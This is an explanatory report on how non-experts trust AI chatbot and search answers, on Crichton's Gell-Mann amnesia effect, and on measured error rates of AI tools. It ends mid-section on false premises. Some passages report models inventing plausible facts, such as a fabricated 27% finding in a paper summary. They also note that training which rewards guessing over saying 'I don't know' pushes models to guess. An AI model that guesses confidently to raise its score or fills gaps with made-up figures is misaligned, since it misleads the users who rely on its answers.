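# Trust in AI search and chatbot answers among non-experts, and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect

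## What does it mean to trust an AI answer?

An AI answer is a reply that a language model writes, either in a chatbot such as ChatGPT or at the top of a search page. People trust the answer when they believe it is accurate. They often can't judge this well, because people mostly look up what they don't already know, so they have little to compare the answer with. Researchers who study how people use computers have therefore tried to measure how closely people's trust in these tools matches the tools' accuracy. One worry is Gell-Mann amnesia, the novelist Michael Crichton's 2002 name for the habit of noticing a source's errors on a subject you know, then trusting it as before on all the others. Crichton was describing newspapers, but chatbots cover even more subjects.

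Looking things up is now an ordinary use of generative AI. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey in nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025.

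### How chatbots and AI search produce answers

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is. Its developers start with billions of adjustable numbers and a huge collection of books, web pages and other writing. A training program runs the model on this text, compares its predictions with the actual next words, and adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Developers then turn the model into a chatbot through further training, which rewards replies that people rate as helpful or that match the known solution to a problem. To answer a question, the program picks one of the probable next words, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Many current models first generate long working notes that the user may never see.

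In this basic procedure, the model doesn't look up facts. What it has learned about tenancy law or drug doses is stored in those billions of numbers, and no separate step checks the finished sentence against the world. The same process produces true and false sentences, with equally good grammar and often an equally assured tone. Researchers call a plausible but false statement a hallucination. Some training makes the problem worse by rewarding guesses. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", a model will score higher by guessing.

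The choice of the next word is also partly random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer another time. For an experiment in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) put each question to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, repeatedly until they had both a correct and an incorrect answer. An ordinary user, who asks once, would see only one of these answers.

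AI search tools retrieve web pages before the model writes its answer. The tool turns the question into search queries and gives the model the text of the pages it finds, along with the question. The model then writes an answer from that text, usually with links. This helps a good deal with recent events and obscure details, and it gives the reader sources to check. But a retrieved page can be wrong or out of date, the model can wrongly combine two pages about different things, and a link can lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence next to it.

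GPT-4.1 had web search switched on when Yazan and colleagues collected their wrong answers. One question was which global investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. No firm had. The web did offer plenty of near misses, such as investments made in 2025 by companies that weren't investment firms, and investments made by investment firms in other years. Chatbots sometimes got this right but more often didn't, and the wrong answer that went into the experiment was BlackRock. A reader would have seen a real company, a believable sum and working links. (The links worked because the researchers threw out the answers with dead ones.)

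### Trust is a belief, reliance is an act

Reliance is what a person does with an answer, whether they accept, change or reject it. It usually goes along with trust, but either can occur alone, so a study that measures one hasn't necessarily measured the other.

Two people can trust a chatbot equally but rely on it differently if one is more confident in their own answer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes a classic view in the field that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. Suppose two people both think a chatbot has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. The first, who puts their own chances at 30%, should take the chatbot's answer, while the second, who puts theirs at 80%, should ignore it.

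Stakes matter too. Somebody may believe that a chatbot is right nine times in ten, act on its answer about the running time of a film, and still phone a pharmacist about a dose. Convenience is another reason to rely on a tool. In the survey that Simon describes, 64% gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while only 21% said they used it because its information was more reliable than what they got elsewhere. So heavy use is weak evidence of strong trust. (Whether trust itself is rising is a separate question, which needs surveys that ask about it directly.)

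If changing an answer is left aside, an answer is either right or wrong and a person either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes:

| | The person accepts the answer | The person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer. If a tool is right 95 times in 100 and a user who can't check its answers accepts them all, five of those acceptances count as overreliance, even though accepting each answer may have been sensible. Underreliance, which means rejecting a correct answer, gets less attention but can also do harm. A person who rejects a correct warning about mixing two medicines is no better off than one who believes a false reassurance.

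The table is also a simplification, because a real AI answer may contain a dozen claims, eleven of them right, and a reader may accept some and reject others. Experiments mostly avoid this difficulty by using questions with a single correct answer.

### Calibration, and why it isn't enough

Calibration is the match between how accurate people think answers are and how accurate they are. If a user reads 100 answers and believes 90 are right when only 75 are, the user overestimates the tool's accuracy by 15 percentage points. If the user then accepts those 90 and rejects the other ten, 15 of the accepted answers are wrong even if all ten rejected answers are wrong too.

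Now suppose the user learns that 75 of the 100 answers are right and decides to reject 25. With no way to tell which answers are wrong, the user can only pick at random, so about three quarters of the rejected answers will be right. The table compares this user with one who accepts everything and one who has some ability to spot errors.

| User | Wrong answers rejected (of 25) | Right answers rejected (of 75) | Share of accepted answers that are right |
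|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Rejects 25 at random | about 6 | about 19 | 75% |
| Rejects 25, with some ability to spot errors | 20 | 5 | 93% |

The users in the second and third rows have the same, exactly correct belief about the tool, but only the user in the third row benefits from it. The user in the second row, who doubts answers at random, rejects 19 correct answers and still accepts the same proportion of wrong ones as the user who accepts everything.

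Doubting answers at random is never the best policy. Suppose accepting a right answer is worth 1 to the user, accepting a wrong one is worth −*c*, and rejecting an answer is worth 0. Accepting all 100 answers is then worth 75 − 25*c*, and accepting a random 75 of them is worth, on average, three quarters of that. If *c* is less than 3, the total is positive and the user does better to accept everything, while if *c* is more than 3, it is negative and the user does better to accept nothing. People can therefore use a tool's average accuracy to decide whether to use it for a given purpose, but not to decide which answers to doubt.

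The detection rate, the share of wrong answers that a person notices are wrong, helps measure this second ability. In the example, the user with some ability to spot errors has a detection rate of 80%. Anyone can reach 100% by calling every answer wrong, so the detection rate should be read alongside the share of right answers that the person calls wrong, which is about 7% for the same user. The two shares should be equal for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and both are 25% for the random doubter.

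An average can also hide differences between subjects. Biswas and colleagues built a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time when judging the grammar of sentences, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures, for an average of 60%. A user who thought it was 60% accurate on every task would be right about the average but would overrate it by 30 points on grammar and underrate it by 30 points on pictures. Real tools' accuracy isn't fixed in this way, but it also varies by subject, and a user who knows only one subject well can directly judge accuracy only in that subject.

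### Nearly everyone is a non-expert

In this report, a non-expert is someone without training in the subject of the question, whatever their general level of education. A cardiologist is an expert on heart rhythms but a non-expert on boilers, inheritance tax and the history of Peru. Since nobody has training in more than a few subjects, nearly every user is a non-expert for most of the questions they could ask.

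Many people ask chatbots about subjects in which they have no training. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 20% of adults use chatbots to get medical advice. Far fewer than 20% of adults have medical training. But people also use chatbots for subjects they know. In the same survey, 38% of employed adults said they use chatbots for tasks at work, where many of them presumably know enough to catch some mistakes. This matters because Gell-Mann amnesia can only occur if people sometimes see what a source says about a subject they know.

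Studies often measure how well people know a subject by asking them. Yazan and colleagues had participants rate their familiarity with the topic of each question on a seven-point scale. These ratings measure felt familiarity, or how well people think they know a subject, which may differ from how well they would do on a test of it.

### How experiments measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it. Biswas and colleagues asked 240 US adults how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I trust the system that will assist me in completing this task." Such ratings are good for comparing different people, or the same person at two times. They can't show that anyone trusts too much, because no level of agreement is the correct one. For that reason, the same participants also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to answer the next item correctly.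 Comparing these estimates with the AI's true accuracy measures calibration. For example, an estimate of 70 on the grammar task, where the assistant was right 30% of the time, is 40 points too high.

Yazan and colleagues asked participants four questions, on a seven-point scale, about how much they trusted chatbots in general. They asked at the end of the experiment, after each participant had seen six chatbot answers, so the ratings may reflect those answers as well as any opinion participants already had.

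In a bet, people stake something on their opinion. In each of 30 rounds, participants in a study by Biswas and colleagues chose between answering a question themselves and letting the AI answer for them, with a bonus of up to £3 that depended on performance. This measures reliance, and the small bonus gives people a reason not to claim trust they don't feel. The choice mainly reflects their view of the tool as a whole, since they are deciding who should answer, not whether a particular answer is true. After every round, the screen showed the correct answer. This outside feedback lets researchers track how beliefs change from round to round, but people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject at home seldom get anything like it.

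Researchers study trust in particular answers by planting wrong ones and counting how often people accept them. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions with four options each, and showed a chatbot's answer beside each question. For each participant, three randomly chosen answers were wrong and the other three were right. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other tool, and a browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited. Choosing the chatbot's option when it was wrong counted towards overreliance, and choosing another option when the chatbot was right counted towards underreliance.

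An error rate of one half is useful for the statistics but doesn't show how often chatbots err in ordinary use. The researchers had planned to take all six questions from a public collection that models had answered badly, but they found that current models could answer most of the collection and had to write five questions themselves. Agreement with the chatbot is also an imperfect sign that it persuaded anyone, because the planted answers were the most common misleading answers in search results, and some participants might have reached them unaided. A comparison group with no chatbot would show how many, but this experiment compared only a warm chatbot with a neutral one.

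Error reports are the most direct way to measure a detection rate. Researchers show people a set of answers, some of them wrong, and either ask which ones contain a mistake or watch whether anyone points one out unprompted. The two methods can give quite different results because people read more suspiciously when asked to look for errors than when they just want to know how long to boil an egg. Detection rates from prompted searches therefore probably overstate how often people notice errors in daily use. A person's error reports can also be inconsistent with their agreement with the chatbot. Someone who suspects an answer is wrong but has no better one may report the doubt when asked and still choose the chatbot's option.

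## What is the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, and is it real?

Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*, described the effect in "Why Speculate?", a talk he gave to the International Leadership Forum in La Jolla, California, in April 2002. He thought that newspapers and television had largely stopped reporting what had happened and started guessing what would happen next. He argued that audiences put up with this partly because they give the media far more credit than it deserves.

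Crichton's example is a newspaper reader who reads an article on a subject they know well and finds it full of mistakes. For Crichton the subject was show business, and for Murray Gell-Mann, a physicist with a Nobel Prize, it was physics. Some articles swap cause and effect, and Crichton called these "wet streets cause rain" stories. The reader is annoyed or amused, then turns to the foreign news, forgets the mistakes, and reads about Palestine as though the paper were more reliable there.

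Gell-Mann did no research on the effect. Crichton had once discussed it with him, and joked that he was "dropping a famous name" to make himself and the effect sound more important. Crichton offered no data, though the name makes the effect sound like a laboratory finding. He had told his audience at the start that he would imitate the media and speculate without any facts. The idea wasn't quite new either. Wikipedia's *Gell-Mann amnesia effect* traces a similar "law" of the journalist Erwin Knoll to 1982. It says that newspapers are completely accurate, except on the rare story you happen to know about yourself.

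Crichton thought people were less forgiving in the rest of life. If an acquaintance keeps lying or exaggerating, you soon discount what they say. Courts have the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (false in one thing, false in everything), under which a witness who lies about one matter loses credibility on the rest. He said amnesia was the only possible explanation for treating newspapers differently.

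### Three claims in one story

Crichton's story combines three claims, and researchers could test each without the others:

- People notice more of a source's errors on subjects they know than on subjects they don't.
- After noticing those errors, they trust the source on other subjects as much as before.
- The source is about as inaccurate on those other subjects.

The charge that readers are irrational holds only if three things are true: they notice errors in coverage of their own subjects, they go on trusting the foreign news as much as before, and the foreign news is no better. A physicist reading a newspaper with a poor science desk and excellent foreign correspondents would have the experience Crichton described, but would be right to trust the foreign news, even if only by luck.

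Most readers don't know whether some sections of a newspaper are more accurate than others. They should probably assume some similarity, so an error in the science pages should lower their trust in the foreign news at least a little. How much it should fall depends on what they have seen before. Suppose a reader has found 5 bad articles in 100 and expects the same rate in future. One more bad article makes it 6 in 101, which raises the expected rate from 5% to about 5.9%. That change is too small to show in how the reader treats the next page. It can therefore be correct to trust a source almost as much after a single mistake as before it.

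Crichton's case is stronger because he had many bad articles in mind rather than one. But a reader who has seen many bad articles has also had many chances to lower their trust, and may have done so long ago. Turning the page doesn't show that they haven't, because people read plenty of things they only half believe.

### Errors the reader can't see

There is also an explanation that involves no forgetting. Suppose a source is wrong 10% of the time on every subject. A reader catches 80% of its errors on a familiar subject and 10% on an unfamiliar one, and never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one. (These numbers are invented.)

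| | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject |
|---|---|---|
| Answers read | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 10 |
| Errors the reader notices | 8 | 1 |
| Errors the reader misses | 2 | 9 |

The source looks eight times better on the unfamiliar subject, though it is equally bad on both. This reader could remember all eight errors and still honestly report that the source seems much better elsewhere.

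The reader still makes the mistake of treating the errors they saw as all the errors there were. To correct this, they would have to divide the number they saw by their detection rate, which gives 10 errors on both the familiar subject (8 ÷ 0.8) and the unfamiliar one (1 ÷ 0.1). But they don't know their detection rate on the unfamiliar subject, because they don't know how many errors they missed.

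With these detection rates, the source would have to get 80 answers in 100 wrong on the unfamiliar subject before the reader noticed eight errors. If a source was wrong 5% of the time on the familiar subject and 20% on the unfamiliar one, the reader would notice four errors per hundred answers on the familiar subject and two on the unfamiliar one. The source would seem to make half as many errors on the unfamiliar subject when it actually made four times as many. The reader also underestimates the overall error rate. If only ten of every hundred questions are about the familiar subject, the reader of the original source notices an average of 0.8 errors in those ten and 0.9 in the other ninety, so a source that makes ten errors in a hundred seems to make fewer than two.

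The two explanations call for different remedies. A reader who had forgotten the errors would only need a reminder, but a reader who never noticed them needs someone else to point them out. Newspapers rarely do this. Slate described a study of US dailies in which people with first-hand knowledge of the events found factual errors in 1,220 stories. The papers printed corrections for 23 of them, less than 2%.

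Users of AI say they catch more errors on subjects they know. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) asked users of ChatGPT to recall times when it had been wrong. Most thought they could generally tell, especially if they knew the subject. One participant sometimes suspected an error only because the answer seemed "a weird way to say it". People can recall only the errors they noticed, so these accounts can't give a detection rate, and only experiments can show how much more people catch on familiar subjects. Some participants had begun with high expectations and grown cautious after seeing mistakes. If that caution extended to subjects on which they had seen no mistakes, it is the opposite of Gell-Mann amnesia.

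### Are newspapers as bad as Crichton thought?

One objection is that experts find far less wrong with the press than the story assumes. *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, is by someone with a doctorate in geometry who now works in biomedical research. The post uses "Gell-Mann effect" only for the first part of the story, in which experts find that press coverage of their subject is fundamentally wrong. The writer reports never having experienced this, but limits the claim to non-political stories in leading papers such as the *New York Times*.

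The author gives only a few examples, but they are specific. A *New York Times* explainer on hyperbolic geometry was excellent, though it drew on an academic group's work. Colleagues who study circadian rhythms, the body's daily cycles, raved about a long feature on their field. A scientist complained in a talk about headlines that credited Neanderthal genes with making people early risers, when those genes explain only a little of the variation. His talk was called "Are neanderthals keeping me up at night?", a title that was just as oversimplified and also reversed the direction of the effect.

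The author suspects that experts enjoy catching journalists out and treat small errors as proof that the journalist understood nothing. If so, experts overestimate the error rate on their own subjects. In the worked example, a reader who also wrongly faulted five of the 90 right answers on the familiar subject would count 13 errors when there were only ten. Such a reader has less reason to distrust the rest of the paper than they think.

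The author admits that three examples from one person are weak evidence, and that a close relation is a journalist. The post also reviews four studies of science news, with mixed results. A 2004 study found that most newspaper articles conveyed the research accurately. A 2012 study found a misleading slant in news coverage of 21 out of 41 clinical trials, though it mostly matched the slant in the press releases and the scientists' own abstracts. In the comments, an AI researcher called popular articles on AI research horribly misleading.

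The best reply to the post comes from surveys of newspaper accuracy, in which researchers send published stories to people named in them and ask them to identify errors. Jonathan Stray, who writes about journalism, reproduces a table of eight such studies from 1936 to 2005, in which 41% to 61% of stories contained an error. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) separates factual errors, such as a wrong name or date, from matters of judgement, such as sensationalism. People named in the stories found at least one factual error in 48% of 3,287 stories from 14 US newspapers, and in 60% of 504 stories from five Swiss regional papers.

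So errors are common, at least outside the most prestigious papers, but mostly small. Misquotations and inaccurate headlines were the most common, and the US group rated factual errors 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). Earlier research also found that reporters and the people they quote often disagree about what counts as an error. Most of these errors are less serious than reversing cause and effect, as in "wet streets cause rain". A physicist who finds a garbled quotation in the science pages has a reason to be careful with quotations in the foreign news, but not much reason to doubt that the events took place.

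### Judging the whole by a part

Another LessWrong post, *Gell-Mann checks*, argues that a source's errors on a familiar subject are a fair sample of its work only if it handles every subject in the same way. The user cleo scrolls had a philosophy teacher who seemed coherent until he talked about nuclear power, which he plainly didn't understand. His errors there aren't a fair sample of his philosophy, because a philosophy teacher doesn't claim to handle every subject in the same way. Newspapers do present themselves as generalists, so one that clearly misunderstands nuclear power gives readers some reason to doubt its politics pages.

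Even then, cleo scrolls argues, some subjects are harder than others. Bad coverage of AI is weaker evidence against a newspaper than bad coverage of economics, because a journalist new to AI has to choose between eminent experts who disagree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a newspaper is either careless, with 40% of its articles wrong on every subject, or careful, with 10% wrong on ordinary subjects such as sport and local politics and 30% wrong on hard ones such as quantum physics. A reader who thinks these equally likely should expect 25% of the sports articles to be wrong. An error in an article on local politics makes "careless" four times as likely as "careful", which raises that figure to 34%. An error in an article on quantum physics would instead raise it from 25% to only 27%, because even the careful newspaper often gets quantum physics wrong.

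This also weakens Crichton's comparison with ordinary life. His examples are people who lie or exaggerate, and the courtroom maxim is about untruthful witnesses. Dishonest people are likely to mislead others on any subject, whereas ignorance is often limited to one. People don't usually fire a good plumber for being wrong about the French Revolution. As far as anyone knows, Crichton's bad journalists misunderstood physics rather than lied about it.

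But sources rarely have completely separate parts. In the post's example, the teacher who lectures confidently on nuclear power without noticing their own confusion may do the same with Hegel. A newspaper's desks share editors, deadlines and standards. When Porlezza and colleagues asked people why they thought the errors had happened, those in the US blamed the reporter's lack of understanding for 26% of the flawed stories and deadline pressure for 19%. A reporter who doesn't understand physics may understand the Middle East well, but deadlines affect every page. Errors made in haste are therefore better evidence about the rest of the paper than errors made from ignorance. Readers usually can't tell which kind they have found, so it makes sense for them to lower their trust in the rest of the paper somewhat, but less than in the science pages.

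### Has anyone tested it?

No published experiment appears to test the whole effect directly, for newspapers or chatbots. According to Wikipedia, it isn't formally recognised in the psychological literature. For a direct test, researchers would need a source whose accuracy they knew on two subjects, one familiar to participants and one unfamiliar. They would measure participants' trust in the source on the unfamiliar subject before and after participants caught errors on the familiar one, and compare the results with those of a group who saw no errors. Experiments on carry-over do part of this, but they don't by themselves show how well people catch errors on subjects they know, or whether a real source is equally inaccurate on others.

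The newspaper surveys come closest. Porlezza and colleagues also had the people who marked errors rate the newspaper on six qualities, including fairness, accuracy and trustworthiness. The average rating was 5.1 out of 7 in the US and 5.5 in Switzerland. These ratings are generous, given that about half of the people had just found a factual error in a story they knew about first-hand, and at first sight they look like amnesia.

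But people did tend to trust the newspaper less when its story had more errors. In the US, the number of factual errors had a correlation of −0.45 with trust in the story and −0.24 with trust in the newspaper. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship in which trust falls as errors rise. Squaring the US correlations shows that the number of errors was associated with about 20% of the variation in trust in the story and 6% of the variation in trust in the newspaper. The Swiss correlations were weaker, at −0.23 for the story and −0.17 for the newspaper.

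So people who found more errors trusted the whole newspaper less, though the link was weaker than for the story itself. A sensible reader would show the same pattern, since one story is only a small part of the evidence about a newspaper. The figures don't prove that errors caused the distrust, because nobody measured trust beforehand, and people who already disliked a newspaper may have looked harder for its mistakes. The ratings also didn't separate trust in the newspaper's coverage of the story's subject from trust in its coverage of other subjects, and Crichton's claim is about that difference. But the surveys make complete amnesia, in which errors have no effect on trust in the rest of the newspaper, unlikely.

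An older US survey also counts slightly against the effect. The American Society of Newspaper Editors commissioned telephone interviews with 3,000 adults in 1998. Associated Press' *Errors, Sensationalism Hurt Papers' Credibility* (1998) reports that those with first-hand knowledge of a news story were the most critical of news accuracy. About 31% of the adults had been the subject of a story or had talked to a reporter for one, and 31% of that group had found errors in the story. If they had all gone on trusting other stories as before, they should have been no more critical than anyone else. But people who appear in newspapers differ from the rest of the public, and some may have been critical already.

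### From newspapers to chatbots

Several writers have applied Crichton's idea to AI. Julian King, who works in evaluation, writes in *AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect* (2025) that when he has an AI tool draft something on a topic he knows well, as he often does, he always has to correct it. Yet when he was in a supermarket and asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the best gluten-free flour for fish batter, he accepted its recommendation of white rice flour without knowing whether it was any good. In *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, Jim Nielsen recounts that he had been discussing another blogger's "Jeopardy Phenomenon" when a reader told him that Crichton had already named something very similar.

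The behaviour King admits to isn't clearly irrational. He mostly corrects the drafts for nuance and voice, and a tool that can't get his voice right may still give correct information about flour. A bland dinner is also a minor mistake that King could notice himself. He worries more about literature reviews. An evaluator studying an unfamiliar field may ask an AI tool to summarise the research, then base a whole evaluation on errors they had no way of seeing.

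In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. The summary, produced in April 2026, included a finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack hadn't studied memory, and the figure appeared nowhere in their paper. They had run poetry workshops with two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol, and analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. The summary also had the wrong year. It was well written and sounded confident, and Illingworth says he caught the error only because the paper was his.

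This is good evidence that an expert can see an error that other readers would miss, though it is only one case. It isn't an example of amnesia, because Illingworth asks for the original source of every number he intends to repeat, whatever the subject, a habit he had as a researcher long before chatbots. He also reports that the tools have become much better since April and that he now gets almost no invented references. Someone who gives little weight to an error from an old model may have good reason to, because a chatbot's developer can replace the model within months, while a newspaper's habits may last for decades.

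A newspaper has one reporter for physics and another for the Middle East, while a chatbot may use the same model for both. An error on one subject therefore seems to be stronger evidence about a chatbot's reliability on other subjects than about a newspaper's. But a single model's skill can be very uneven. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) describes this as "jagged intelligence", in which a model is better than any human on some tasks but has brittle and often puzzling failures on others. People who are very good at one task are usually at least passable at similar ones, so users may expect the same of a chatbot and overestimate or underestimate it.

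The kind of error therefore matters, as it does with newspapers. A wrong answer about an obscure point of tenancy law may only mean that the model's training included little text on it, which is little reason to doubt its answers about chemistry. The invented 27% is more worrying because the error had little to do with poetry or the environment. A model that fills a gap with a plausible number in one summary could do the same on any other subject.

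Errors in a newspaper also have more chances to be noticed. Thousands of people read the same article, and if some of them are experts, one may write in to complain. A chatbot usually writes its answer for one person, and an expert may never see it.

The errors that experts notice may also come from unusually hard questions. Illingworth asked about the contents of one specialised paper, whereas thousands of web pages answer a beginner's question about climate change. If people ask harder questions about their own subjects than about other subjects, the errors they catch will make a chatbot look less reliable than it is on those other subjects. Some of their trust in its answers there would then be justified, even though it looks like amnesia.

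## Are AI answers less accurate on subjects the user does not know?

Gell-Mann amnesia is a mistake only if a source is about as inaccurate on other subjects as on the reader's own. For a chatbot, this depends mostly on what people ask. Cardiologists and plumbers ask different questions about the heart, and a chatbot that nearly always gets one kind right may often get the other kind wrong, even though it writes both answers by the same procedure.

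### How often are AI answers wrong?

Recent estimates run from under 5% to 45%, mainly because researchers count different things as errors.

The highest figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. (ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old.) The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sources, context and the handling of opinion, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of answers; for example, some links led to pages that didn't support the claim. Only 20% had a significant accuracy problem, and that figure is fairer to compare with other tests. The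 journalists may also have been strict, since chatbots compete with their employers for readers.

BBC journalists had done a similar test in December 2024. Among the answers they rated, the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25% in about six months.

Newer models did much better in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on the day's news in February 2026. Each day for two weeks, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages. Six models answered them with web search switched on, and a program marked any choice but the correct one as an error. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, though writing the questions may have given it an advantage. Grok 4 got 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller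 model, got 69.0%.

But people don't usually give a chatbot five options. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy across the models fell from 87% to about 71%. Three AI judges scored the replies by comparing them with the correct answers.

Long answers also have more chances to go wrong. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error, such as a wrong date or number, in about 30% of answers. The judges were AI models that Forum AI had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. A chatbot could have this error rate even if most of its individual claims were true. If each answer makes 12 claims, and each claim has an independent 97% chance of being true, about 31% of answers will contain a mistake.

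The AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers above its search results, on 4,326 factual questions for the *New York Times*. GPT-5 compared each reply with the known answer. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the newspaper's article, 85% were right in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Google objected that the questions, from a public set called SimpleQA, contained errors and didn't resemble real searches. The second objection has some force because OpenAI built the set from questions that at least one AI model had failed, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The error rate on ordinary factual searches is therefore probably below 9%.

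*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, split the resulting Overviews into 98,020 claims, and compared each claim with the pages it cited. About 4% of the claims conflicted with those pages, and another 7% didn't appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. These figures measure agreement with the cited pages rather than accuracy, because a claim can be true without being on the cited page, and the page can be wrong.

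The results for health questions look much worse. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and graded the AI Overviews against lists of points that doctors had written for each question. GPT-4.1 did the grading, and in a check on other answers it agreed with doctors slightly more closely than doctors agreed with one another. The Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Answers also lost accuracy points for leaving things out, and omissions explained 89% of that loss, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were false.

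The measured rate of outright errors depended on how the grader looked for them. Where the doctors' list had a general item about false statements, 93% of answers passed it. But for 2,065 questions, doctors had named a specific wrong or dangerous claim to look for, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The Overview contained such a claim in 22% of those cases. Some answers with a dangerous claim had passed the general check.

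Other tests measure how much models can recall. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, asks models difficult factual questions and subtracts the percentage they get wrong from the percentage they get right. Declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The best score is now 54, by Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 has the most right answers, at 68%, but scores 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%.

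AI models sometimes get even easy questions wrong. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* measures how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt, rather than just once. The top score was 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

### Why accuracy varies by subject

In the broadcasters' study, the quality of answers depended more on the question than on the chatbot. The four chatbots were within four percentage points of one another on accuracy. But journalists found significant problems, not counting problems with sources, in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake.

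The accuracy of AI answers depends partly on how much people have written about a subject, and where. Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 errors and found that over 70% arose because the model had failed to find a relevant page or had found one with different details. When a model found the right page, it nearly always took the right answer from it. The failures were concentrated on local events and little-known names. Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. The models read Hindi well enough, but their searches kept leading them to English pages. For example, when asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, a model found an English-language shipping site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%, but the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%.

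Something similar may happen within a single language. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate. But on rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models presented one nation's rule as if it applied to all four, and a person in Cardiff who doesn't know that the rule differs in Wales has no reason to ask about it.

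When few web pages cover a subject, a single page can determine the AI's answer. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post naming himself the winner of an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists. A day later, Google's AI answer ranked him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists. A false post about the boiling point of water would be unlikely to have the same effect, because thousands of other pages give the correct figure.

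Models also sometimes fail to recall facts that they have stored. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes research at Google and Israel's Technion which found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but couldn't recall about a third without extra reasoning. So part of the unevenness in accuracy may depend on how long a model reasons, and a quick answer may be worse than the model's best.

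AI answers also go wrong when facts have changed recently. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer even included the date of Francis's death. In another answer, Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Switching web search off cut accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points in the tests by Suzgun and colleagues, but search doesn't help if the model relies on an old page or misreads a new one. When a data analyst in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the AI Overview he got stated that there were no credible reports of the death, even though a newspaper headline about it appeared directly below.

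Experts are well placed to catch outdated answers, because they tend to hear about changes in their own field. A pharmacist knows when the guidance on a drug has changed. Someone who last thought about the subject five years ago may be reassured by an outdated answer because it matches what they remember.

Sources may also disagree. Google's AI Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three pages the Overview linked to, one didn't mention the opening, one was vague about it, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years. The death toll in Myanmar was hard to get right for a related reason. The count kept rising, so articles from different days gave different totals, each correct at the time. Questions of judgement are harder still, because a better source may not settle them. Journalists found significant problems in 40% of answers to "Is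 Viktor Orbán a dictator?", again not counting problems with sourcing.

### Questions that contain a mistake

AI answers can also be wrong because the question itself contains a mistake, called a false premise. Non-experts are more likely to ask such questions.

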